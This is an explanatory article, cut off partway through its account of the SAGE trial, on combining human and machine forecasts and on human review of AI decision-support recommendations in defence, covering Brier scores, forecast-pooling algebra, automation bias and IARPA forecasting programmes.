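# Hybrid Human–Machine Forecasting and the Review of Machine Recommendations in Defence

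## What is being forecast, recommended and reviewed?

Hybrid human–machine forecasting combines a person's judgement with a computer model to estimate the probability of an event. A related task in defence is the review of machine recommendations, in which software proposes a target, an identification or a plan, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. Much of the same research applies to both tasks, but they differ in whether anyone can find out afterwards if the person or the software was right.

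Suppose an analyst covers a disputed border. A statistical model puts the probability of an armed clash within 90 days at 30%, and she has to decide what figure to report. Such questions are standard. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded five university groups to predict hundreds of outcomes, and *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* gives the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea as an example. Suppose also that a targeting officer in the same headquarters is looking at a building that software has flagged as an enemy command post. He can pass it on for attack, ask for more intelligence or drop it.

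The analyst's question can be answered after 90 days if someone wrote down beforehand what counts as a clash, including whether warning shots do, and whose report settles it. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a later IARPA programme in which every question had resolution criteria that specified a source, a threshold and a date. One resolved question is little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, since a forecast of 30% is compatible with either outcome. A few hundred are enough to compare the analyst with the model, or either with the two combined.

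The targeting officer may never find out what the building was used for. If the strike goes ahead, later imagery shows a ruined building, which is poor evidence of who was working in it. If he turns the recommendation down, quite possibly nobody looks at the building again. His decision therefore determines which evidence turns up. Even full knowledge of the building's use would settle only part of the matter, because the recommendation to strike also depends on the expected harm to civilians and on the alternatives to attacking. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that a human must determine whether an attack is lawful. No later event settles that question, whereas the analyst's forecast can be checked once its date has passed.

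The line between forecasts and recommendations is a little blurred. A 90% forecast of a border clash may lead a commander to reinforce the border and so prevent the clash, and the forecast then scores badly even though it was sensible. Part of a recommendation can also become a forecast. If the software gives an 80% probability that a building is a command post, an analyst can score such probabilities on the buildings friendly troops later enter, though those are unlikely to be a fair sample of everything the software flagged.

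### What decision-support systems do

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations to a human who formally decides. Blanchard and Bruun's 2025 study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, sorts their functions into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (for example, where enemy troops will move) and prescribing (nominating a target or a best course of action). One system may do any or all of these, so the same person often sees forecasts and recommendations on the same screen.

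A hypothetical case in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* shows how closely forecasting, recommendation and review mix. The software combines intercepted communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only assets already on station. The software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its damage estimate. The officers must now weigh a forecast of harm against the chance of losing the target, and most of what they know about either comes from the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such a system shapes the decision before a human is involved, and that people under time pressure will find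 its recommendations hard to verify independently.

Blanchard and Bruun contrast decision-support systems with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Review is therefore especially important for decision-support systems, because a reviewer can still stop a false identification from causing harm. The difference can depend on a system's setting. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an automatic mode, in which the system does.

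In *What is Human in Judgment?* (May 2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin judged that most military decision-support systems were still in research and development, with some now in the field. The tasks they list include telling friendly forces from hostile ones, routing units, allocating supplies and prioritising medical care. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations) uses the Maven Smart System to analyse intelligence and operations data, and that the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, readiness and budgeting. The Marine Corps has opened it to all its commands. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that some 5,500 Marines used it in a single month last summer and that the Corps now files its situation reports through it. Foreign Policy's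 *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that AI tools helped US forces synthesise intelligence, prioritise targets and build strike packages in the war with Iran. Much of the use is more routine than targeting, but a staff officer who checks a machine's supply estimate must also decide whether to trust it, though with less at stake.

### Three ways to join person and machine

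An organisation can **pool** an analyst's estimate with a model's. The analyst writes down her probability before she sees the model's, and a fixed rule then combines the two. If her estimate is 50% and the model's is 30%, a simple average gives 40%. Because the rule is set in advance, nobody has to decide case by case which estimate to trust. Pooling requires outputs that a formula can combine, so it suits probabilities much better than plans.

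The machine can **advise** while the person decides. The analyst sees the 30% and then chooses her own figure; the officer sees the flagged building and decides what to do. The result depends on whether the person can tell good advice from bad. This is by far the most studied arrangement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments, mostly from outside defence, and in more than 95% of the systems a human made the final decision after input from the algorithm.

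Or it can **divide** the work, so that the machine handles some cases and people handle the rest. A headquarters might leave routine supply forecasts to the model and keep its analysts for coups and border incidents. Experiments on this are scarce, and only three in the 2024 collection fixed in advance which sub-tasks went to the human and which to the AI. In an automated update covering experiments with generative AI, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) found better results where humans and AI divided the labour to some degree. This comparison is exploratory, and the experiments with a division of labour may differ from the rest in other ways. Splitting one task into parts is also not quite the same as sharing out whole cases. In practice, somebody must know beforehand which cases suit the machine, and Benjamin and colleagues point out that often nobody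 does.

Real systems mix the arrangements. SAGE, the forecasting platform that Benjamin and colleagues built for the IARPA programme, showed some of its paid online forecasters a statistical model's forecast and left them free to use or ignore it, which is advising. It then merged their forecasts with the models', which is pooling. It also steered people towards questions that had attracted few forecasts, a mild form of dividing. But once a participant has seen the model's forecast, her estimate is no longer independent of it, so pooling the two may count the same information twice. The team also recognised that people who trusted the models too much might stop adding what they privately knew.

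### Scoring a forecast

Probability forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the analyst says 0.8 and the clash happens, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not happen, she scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

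It also makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the true chance of a clash is *q* and the analyst reports *p*. Her expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

She cannot change the term *q*(1 − *q*), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, while reporting 1 gives 0.20. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, designed the score with this in mind. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that existing scoring schemes encouraged forecasters to aim for a better score instead of saying what they expected.

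Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so a forecast of 0.8 for a clash also counts as a forecast of 0.2 for no clash. With two outcomes, this gives exactly double the score from the formula above.

| Forecast of a clash | What happens | One outcome scored (0 to 1) | Both outcomes summed (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Clash | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | No clash | 0.64 | 1.28 |
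| 0.3 | Clash | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | No clash | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | Either | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both versions of the Brier score are in current use. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) scores from 0 to 1, so a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Benjamin and colleagues score from 0 to 2, and the same forecaster gets 0.50. A score of 0.30 is therefore worse than always saying 50% on the first scale, but much better on the second. Halving the 0-to-2 score makes it comparable only for questions with two outcomes, and 193 of the 398 questions in the SAGE trial had between three and five. Even on a common scale, one set of questions may be easier than another, so a Brier score means very little without its question set. Scores compare forecasters fairly when the forecasters answered the same questions over the same period.

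The score partly depends on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way. It rained half the time when the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they put it below 20%. They could tell wet periods from dry ones, but they were far too confident when they predicted rain.

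Good calibration alone is not worth much. In a separate example Brier took ten forecasts for occasions on three of which it rained. Someone who said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale. The actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19. *How to measure metacognition* sets out the standard way to split the (undoubled) score:

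score = *O* + *C* − *R*.

Here *O* is the variance of the outcomes, *C* is the penalty for poor calibration, and *R* is resolution, the credit for separating the likelier occasions from the less likely. The constant 30% forecast has *C* = 0 and *R* = 0, so its score is *O* = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, half of Brier's 0.42. Similarly, if clashes occur in one quarter out of twenty, the border analyst can write "5%" in every report and be well calibrated without ever warning anyone of a clash.

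### Better than the person, or better than both?

Claims that a human–machine team "improves performance" usually leave out what it improves on. The team achieves augmentation if it does better than the human alone. It achieves synergy if it also does better than the machine alone, which is a much harder test.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone illustrate the difference between augmentation and synergy with an experiment that used the same set-up for several civilian tasks. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. This was augmentation, because the advice improved people's accuracy by 14 points, but not synergy, because the AI alone was more accurate still. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, which shows both augmentation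 and synergy.

Most studies cannot distinguish these situations because they don't measure the machine's performance alone. In the 2026 update, 1,955 measured effects compare the team with the human alone, but only 171 allow the test for synergy. On average, teams outperformed unaided humans by 0.53 standard deviations but did worse than the better of the human or machine alone by 0.35. Augmentation is still a reasonable goal where law or policy requires a human decision, because the machine cannot then be used alone. The border forecast has no such requirement, so an agency that settles for augmentation there may be paying analysts to make the model's forecasts less accurate.

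### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error, a distinction Kahn and colleagues take from earlier research on automation. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, as when the officer passes on the "command post" and it is a clinic. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when the analyst overlooks reports of troops massing because the model's figure has not changed. Omissions are easier to miss because there is no recommendation on file to check. The ICRC worries that a person who attacks solely on a system's output has become a "human rubber stamp", and notes that the bias is stronger under pressure.

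Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is relying on a machine less than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. The same person can show both faults, for example by accepting a machine's target identifications without checking them while ignoring its weather forecasts.

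Both definitions depend on how much reliance the machine's accuracy warrants, so a single bad outcome does not establish either fault. Suppose the software is right about 90 flagged buildings in 100, and the officer has no other information about any of them. If he accepts all 100 identifications, he will make ten errors of commission without having relied on the machine more than he should. Whether a one-in-ten error rate is good enough for an attack is a separate question. If a fresh image shows ambulances outside one of the buildings and he accepts that identification anyway, he has relied on the machine too much. An officer who rejects all 100 makes no errors of commission but rejects 90 correct identifications, so a unit that wants to know how well its people review has to count wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances.

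## How are human and machine forecasts combined, and why can the mix beat its best member?

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, argued that discarding the less accurate of two forecasts of the same event wastes information. The discarded forecast may rest on evidence that the better one ignores, or it may assume a different relationship between the same variables. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to choose the weights, and found that the combined set could have a lower mean squared error than either original. Twenty years later, when there were some 200 publications on the subject, Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, called the results "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining forecasts makes them more accurate.

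Much of this work concerned quantities such as national output, but the argument also applies to probabilities because the Brier score is a mean squared error. (All Brier scores in this section use the 0-to-1 scale.) If an agency already has its analysts' probability of a border clash and is offered a model, it should ask whether adding the model's forecasts would improve the analysts' figure. A model can do that even if it is less accurate than the analysts.

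### Where the gain comes from

Call the existing forecast *g*, the machine's forecast *f* and the outcome *y* (1 or 0, as in the Brier score). The disagreement between the forecasts is *d* = *f* − *g*, and the error of the existing forecast is *e* = *g* − *y*. A combined forecast starts at *g* and moves some fraction λ of the way towards *f*:

*h* = *g* + λ*d*.

The agency keeps its existing forecast when the machine's weight, λ, is 0, switches to the machine's forecast when λ is 1, and takes the simple average when λ is 0.5. If the analysts' forecast is 40% and the machine's forecast is 60%, λ = 0.25 gives 45%.

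The error of the combined forecast is *e* + λ*d*, so its Brier score is

E[(*e* + λ*d*)²] = E[*e*²] + 2λE[*de*] + λ²E[*d*²],

where E[ ] means the average over many questions. The first term is the existing forecast's own score, and the last is a penalty for moving away from it, which is never negative. A move towards the machine therefore helps only if E[*de*] is negative. That happens when the machine tends to be lower than the existing forecast on questions where the existing forecast was too high, and higher where it was too low. The best weight and the resulting improvement are

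λ* = −E[*de*] / E[*d*²]  and  gain = E[*de*]² / E[*d*²].

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) uses this derivation to separate a model's value as a replacement from its value in a combination. Large disagreements with the existing forecast are valuable only if they correspond to its mistakes.

Suppose a crowd of analysts scores 0.16 and a machine scores 0.20, and that when someone multiplies their errors together on each question, the products average 0.14. Since *d* is the machine's error minus the crowd's,

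E[*de*] = 0.14 − 0.16 = −0.02, and

E[*d*²] = 0.20 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.14 = 0.08.

The best weight on the machine is 0.02/0.08 = 0.25, the gain is 0.02²/0.08 = 0.005, and the combined forecast scores 0.155. The machine's score is 25% worse than the crowd's, but adding its forecast improves the crowd's score by about 3%.

The outcome depends heavily on the average error product. The table keeps the two individual scores at 0.16 and 0.20 and changes only that.

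| Average error product | Best weight on machine | Score at best weight | Score of simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.138 | 0.140 |
| 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.147 | 0.150 |
| 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.155 | 0.160 |
| 0.16 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.170 |
| 0.17 | −0.50 | 0.155 | 0.175 |

When the average error product reaches 0.16, the gain vanishes because the machine's disagreements with the crowd are no longer related to the crowd's errors. Above that, the best weight on the machine turns negative. The machine's errors then exaggerate the crowd's, so the best forecast is the crowd's forecast moved away from the machine's. The algebra is sound, but lowering a warning because a model has raised one requires some confidence in the historical pattern. In general, some forecast between the two will beat both if the average error product is smaller than each of their individual scores.

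The last column shows that a simple average can miss the gain altogether. With an error product of 0.14, the average scores 0.160, the same as the crowd alone. An average always beats the *average* member, unless the members all agree. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the identity behind this: the squared error of an average equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from that average. Here that is 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16. But beating the average member is of little use when one member is known to be better.

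In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) warns that a more varied crowd is not necessarily more accurate, because the terms of the identity cannot vary independently. A forecaster who guesses at random adds variety but also raises the average error. Douven cites forecasting data in which crowds with a wider spread of estimates made larger errors.

### How alike are the errors?

Error correlation is the degree to which two forecasters are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The error product of 0.14 in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78, if each forecaster's errors average zero. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, language models from different companies, on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three models also tended to overestimate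 the chance of a yes.

Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, taken from earlier research. The figures are probably not directly comparable. Some correlation is unavoidable with yes-or-no events. If everyone puts a coup at 5% and it happens, everyone is wrong by 95 points in the same direction. Even two forecasters who always gave the correct probability would have identical errors. Still, an agency that buys a second and third language model for independent opinions may be getting much less independence than it thinks.

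A model with unusual errors can therefore improve a combined forecast more than a slightly more accurate model would. Aitchison and colleagues built five forecasting systems, each around a different language model, and looked for the best combination of five forecasts per question across 113 questions. The best combination took two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed most from the others'. Combinations without it scored at least 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. The researchers chose the best combination using the same 113 questions they scored it on and give no confidence intervals, so these figures are rough.

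Douven found the same pattern with a different method. He fitted a logistic regression (a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes) to combine 15 models' forecasts on 160 older questions, then tested it on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. The regression gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the rest (rank correlation 0.48), while a model's accuracy had almost no bearing on its weight. The regression scored 0.241 and the simple mean 0.313, where lower is better. That is a big improvement, but the simple mean was a bad baseline, since always answering 50% scores 0.25. Some of the improvement probably came from making overconfident forecasts less extreme, which a single well-calibrated forecaster would not have needed.

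### Rules for combining, and what each corrects

The **simple mean** cancels errors that point in different directions and requires no estimated weights. It works even on repeated runs of one system. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports on a language-model system that searches the news before it answers. Averaging ten runs improved its score from 0.1182 for single runs to 0.1140, and most of the improvement came within the first five runs.

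The **median** limits the effect of one extreme forecast. If three forecasters say 20%, 30% and 90%, the mean is 47% and the median is 30%. Using the median helps if the 90% was a mistake, but does serious harm if it came from the only analyst with a source in the rebel camp. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed five decades of research and found no consensus on whether the mean or the median does better. With just one analyst and one model, the mean and median are the same.

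**Log-odds averaging** takes the mean of the logarithms of the forecasts' odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and converts the result back to a probability. This gives more influence to forecasts near 0 or 1. If an analyst says 50% and a model says 2%, the simple mean is 26%, while the log-odds mean is 12.5%. The lower figure is reasonable if the 2% reflects real knowledge. If the model is overconfident, the rule gives its worst forecasts the most influence. On Douven's 94 questions, the log-odds mean scored 0.360, worse than the mean or the median. A single forecast of exactly 0% also makes the result 0% regardless of the other forecasts, so a unit using this rule should cap extreme forecasts first.

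**Weighting by track record** corrects for unequal accuracy. One of Bates and Granger's methods weights each forecaster in inverse proportion to its past mean squared error. In the worked example, the crowd gets a weight of 0.56 and the machine 0.44, and the combined forecast scores 0.158. This is better than the simple average but worse than the 0.155 that is possible when the correlation between the errors is also known. A variant gives recent squared errors more weight than old ones, so that the weights follow changes in skill. The **recency** of the forecasts themselves also matters when people update at different times, because a forecast made six weeks ago may predate a mobilisation. Crowd platforms can give more weight to both better forecasters and newer forecasts, as *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* describes.

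Using the error correlations as well often doesn't improve the combined forecast in practice, though in theory it should. Early comparisons that Clemen reviews found that forecasters usually did better to ignore correlations when setting weights. Economists call the broader tendency of simple averages to beat sophisticated weights the forecast combination puzzle. Estimation error explains much of it. Clemen and Winkler (1986) noted that estimates of how errors vary together are unstable without large data sets, especially when the forecasts are highly correlated. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) recounts how estimated weights can be further from the optimum than equal weights.

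With enough data, learned weights can beat simple averaging. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorted language-model forecasters into 16 groups and compared 1,121 pairs of weaker models with the strongest model in their group. Each group shared more than 1,000 questions, about half of which were used to fit the weights. With learned weights, 28% of the pairs matched or beat the strongest model, compared with 6% under simple averaging. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest model, though this partly reflects hindsight because the team looked for the best pair on the test questions. The team also split the questions between fitting and testing at random rather than by date, which gives learned weights an advantage they would not have in real forecasting.

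#### Pushing forecasts outwards

Averages of probabilities tend to be too cautious. Suppose two analysts start with no idea how often a militia honours its ceasefires. Each then learns of two different past ceasefires, both honoured. In the simplest model in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017), each analyst should now put the chance that the next one holds at 75%. Someone who knew of all four ceasefires would put it at 83%. Averaging the two forecasts still gives 75%, because it counts the analysts' initial ignorance twice.

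Extremizing corrects this by moving the pooled forecast further from 50%. A common version multiplies the average log-odds by a constant. *AIA Forecaster* used a constant of √3, taken from earlier theoretical work, which turns an average of 70% into about 81%. Extremizing lowered the Brier score of the ten-run pool from 0.1140 to 0.1085.

How far to push the average depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) makes this overlap central to its explanation of why extremizing works. If both analysts had read about the same two ceasefires, 75% would already be correct and any push would be an error. Analysts and language models that read the same news reports often have this kind of overlap. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information can even justify making the average less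 extreme.

They also argue that "outwards" should mean away from the base rate, not away from 50%. Suppose clashes occur in 5% of quarters and the pooled forecast is 30%. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 lowers the forecast to 19%, which weakens the warning even though every forecaster put the risk well above the base rate. Pushing the forecast away from the base rate would raise it.

#### Holding back when the record is short

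When weights rest on few resolved questions, shrinkage limits the damage by blending them with a safer set. Tiwari and colleagues fit one set of weights to all past questions and another to those from a single source, such as a particular market. With *n* resolved questions from that source, the source's weights count for *n*/(*n* + 50) of the blend and the general weights for the rest. The source's weights therefore count for one-sixth after 10 questions and half after 50.

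Others shrink towards equal weights, which is safest when the forecasters are about equally good. In the worked example, however, equal weights would remove the entire gain, and with a slightly higher error product they would make the combined forecast worse than the crowd's own. When the existing forecast is known to be strong, it is a better starting point than the equal-weight average.

### A test on 4,974 questions

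Tiwari and colleagues ran the fullest test so far of whether a weaker language model can improve a stronger existing forecast. They collected 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions from nine sources: two prediction markets, two sets of crowd forecasts and five datasets, such as economic statistics and counts of conflict events. The existing forecast was the market price, the crowd's probability or the average of several standard statistical models. Four language models, two from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family, each produced a probability from the question, the date and the resolution criteria, without access to the existing forecast.

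The team then went through the questions in date order. For each one, it fitted weights using only questions whose outcomes were already known, shrank the source-specific weights as described above, pooled the forecasts and recalibrated the result against earlier pooled forecasts. When fewer than 150 questions in total had been resolved, the system returned the existing forecast. The benchmark was the existing forecast after its own recalibration, so that gains from recalibrating that forecast alone were not credited to the language models.

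That benchmark scored 0.07573. The best language model alone scored 0.09461, which is 24.94% worse. The combination scored 0.07319, an improvement of 3.35% on the benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.80% to 4.90%. Pooling the four language models without the existing forecast scored 0.08731, still worse than the benchmark, so the improvement did not come from finding a better forecaster. With one set of weights for all sources, the improvement was 1.91%. The team detected no advantage from more elaborate machine-learning methods over its own.

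The gain varied a good deal between sources.

| Source of existing forecast | Questions | Gain in Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (prediction market) | 1,904 | 0.0004 | −0.0001 to 0.0009 |
| Manifold (play-money market) | 1,037 | 0.0037 | 0.0024 to 0.0051 |
| ForecastBench crowd questions | 912 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 to 0.0044 |
| INFER (crowd forecasts) | 601 | 0.0048 | 0.0028 to 0.0067 |
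| Statistical models, US economic data | 214 | 0.0079 | 0.0031 to 0.0127 |
| Statistical models, armed-conflict data | 72 | 0.0059 | −0.0006 to 0.0124 |

Markets and crowds with few participants benefited most. The team ranked the market and crowd questions by participation within each source and divided them into quarters. The language models' combined weight was 0.20 in the quarter with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. In a separate check on later questions, the gain fell from 0.0020 to 0.0001 between the same two quarters, and the interval for the busiest quarter includes zero. A likely reason is that a large crowd's forecast already reflects most of the information a language model would provide. But nobody assigned participants to questions at random, so the busy questions may differ in other ways. If the explanation is right, a model would help a desk with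 two analysts more than a forecasting tournament with two thousand entrants.

#### What happens if the model sees the existing forecast

The team repeated the exercise after showing the models the existing forecast. The maximum gain from a weighted combination fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The models moved towards the forecast they saw, with the average gap between the two forecasts shrinking from 12.6 to 7.2 percentage points and the correlation rising from 0.60 to 0.84. The models' own Brier score improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979, so a developer who judged them by their own accuracy would have concluded that showing them the existing forecast was a good idea.

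People who see the model's figure first, as some of SAGE's forecasters did, may lose independence in the same way. This is the statistical case for having people record their own judgement before they see the model's. Spiro looked for signs that language models were already influencing human crowds, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so the result is weak evidence either way. Metaculus users are also practised forecasters, and are probably less inclined to copy a chatbot than a busy staff officer is.

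A model's stated confidence did not help identify the questions on which it would beat the existing forecast. Tiwari and colleagues tested this with four models, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.50, while a prediction based on each model's past record against the existing forecast scored 0.68.

#### How far the result reaches

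The language models made all these forecasts after the events had happened. The team used only questions dated at least 31 days after each model's assigned training cutoff, but it cannot rule out that some outcomes leaked into the training data. As a final check, the team set aside 1,173 later questions. The gain on these was similar, at 0.0023, but the interval includes zero (−0.0004 to 0.0049). The team estimates that confirming an effect of this size takes about 1,800 separate events, and the check had 947. The evidence that a weaker model can help therefore comes mainly from the larger set.

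The models were also old by late 2026, with training data ending in 2023 or 2024, and they could not search for news. It is unclear how newer systems would change the result. In *AIA Forecaster*, a system with search scored 0.126 on a set of busy prediction markets, where lower is better, against 0.111 for the market prices. A mix that gave the system a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than both. On an easier set of market questions, the system scored 0.075 and the prices 0.097, while the mix scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone. When the machine is clearly ahead, the human forecast should be included only if there is evidence that it improves accuracy.

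Better models may also make errors more like people's. Peng and colleagues cite a study by Jeddi, Segovia-Martin and Servan-Schreiber which found that more accurate language models produced forecasts closer to those of human crowds. If so, models lose some independence as they become more accurate, and the value of combining them with human forecasts will not necessarily rise as the models improve.

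### Rare, slow and unfamiliar questions

Every learned weight is an average over questions that have already resolved, and defence has few of them. Tiwari and colleagues found one of their larger gains on conflict questions, but there were only 72 of these, and the interval for the gain includes zero. Their system doesn't use language models until 150 questions have resolved, which would take almost two years for a desk that closes 20 ninety-day questions each quarter. If only ten of those 150 questions concerned coups, five-sixths of the weight for the next coup question would come from the record on other subjects. That is harmless if the model is about as useful on coups as elsewhere. If it isn't, using the borrowed weight raises the expected squared error by E[*d*²] times the squared difference between that weight and the right one.

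Ten questions about the same crisis may provide little more evidence than one. If a ceasefire collapses, for example, forecasts about shelling, refugees and border closures will all go wrong together. Tiwari and colleagues therefore treat related questions as a single event when they calculate uncertainty.

Rare events make the shortage worse, because the weight depends on a handful of them. Suppose the analysts always put the chance of a clash at 5% and the machine always puts it at 15%. If 5 of 100 questions end in a clash, the analysts are right on average and the best weight on the machine is zero. With 7 clashes the best weight is 0.2, and with 3 it is −0.2. Chance alone often shifts the count by two clashes in 100 questions, so the desk could easily collect years of records and still learn a weight with the wrong sign.

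Weights can also go out of date when questions resolve slowly. If a forecast takes a year to resolve, the supplier may well have replaced the model by the time the desk knows how good it was. The old weights are based on the old model's errors, and the new model may be more accurate, more correlated with the analysts, or both. The same problem arises when experienced analysts rotate out.

Learned weights also assume that the machine's disagreements will keep correcting the same kinds of error. A new adversary or type of weapon can make that assumption false without any visible sign, because the formula still returns an equally precise figure. Shrinkage does not protect against this because it corrects for a short record, not for a long one from the wrong circumstances.

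Testing a model on past wars and crises can overstate its skill, because its training data may include the outcomes. In Douven's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions that resolved before its training cutoff and on 44% of those that resolved later. The average forecast of small local models scored 36% worse than that of large commercial models on the full set of questions, but only 9% worse on questions that no model could have seen. An agency that used past crises to set the model's weight in a combined forecast would probably give it far too much influence.

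It can instead write more short-dated questions about related events, such as troop movements, reservist call-ups or airspace closures. These resolve within weeks and build a record faster, although a weight learned on them may not be right for the war itself. Until that record exists, a small fixed weight on the machine is easier to defend than a fitted one, which two border clashes could switch from positive to negative.

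## What did government forecasting programmes find, and did agencies adopt the results?

IARPA paid research teams to forecast world events for most of the 2010s, first with crowds of people and then with people and statistical models together. The first programme, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), was the contest between five university groups that began in 2011. IARPA's programme page, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, gives the goal as better ways to elicit, weight and combine the judgements of many intelligence analysts, but Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* recounts that the teams relied on large crowds of volunteers.

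The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) attribute the team's success to training in base rates and common biases, grouping forecasters in teams, and an algorithm that identified the best forecasters and gave their forecasts more weight. The project called these top forecasters superforecasters.

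ACE's algorithms only combined human forecasts. In September 2016 IARPA invited proposals for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which statistical models would also make forecasts. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* lists two main contractors, Raytheon BBN and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, with the non-profit MITRE as testing partner. The California team built SAGE. According to Mesch's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020), SAGE was more accurate than two competing systems in 2019. Benjamin and colleagues later published a detailed account of that trial, including the results least favourable to SAGE.

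### The SAGE trial

From April to November 2019, forecasters worked on 398 questions that stayed open for two weeks to eight months. Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues (2019), in *SAGE*, give two examples from the platform. One asked in which of three ranges Japan's Nikkei share index would close on a given day, and the other asked whether Pakistan would carry out or suffer an acknowledged national military attack before a given date.

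For about 45% of the trial's questions, as with the Nikkei one, a single series of past values bore directly on the answer. SAGE's software read each of these questions, found the data, fitted a standard time-series model and converted its projection into a probability for each answer. The model forecasters saw was ARIMA, a long-established method that projects a series from its own past values and past errors. IARPA's rules barred the team from choosing data or tuning models by hand for individual questions, and the team sometimes had only a couple of hours' notice of a new data source.

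Simple models did best, partly because few questions had resolved in the early months, so the team had little to train or test complicated models on. The top performer averaged two textbook methods, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, and clearly beat a neural network. On questions without a data series, most of the team's models either covered very few cases or performed poorly.

The forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They earned $20 a week for at least five forecasts and could win prizes for accuracy. SAGE randomly assigned its 547 participants to three groups. One saw historical charts and news articles, another also saw the ARIMA forecast, and the third could also switch models, change the training period or adjust the forecast. Of the 398 questions, 177 had charts and model forecasts. IARPA's evaluators ran a control group of 538 people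 from the same pool on a separate platform that had neither charts nor model forecasts.

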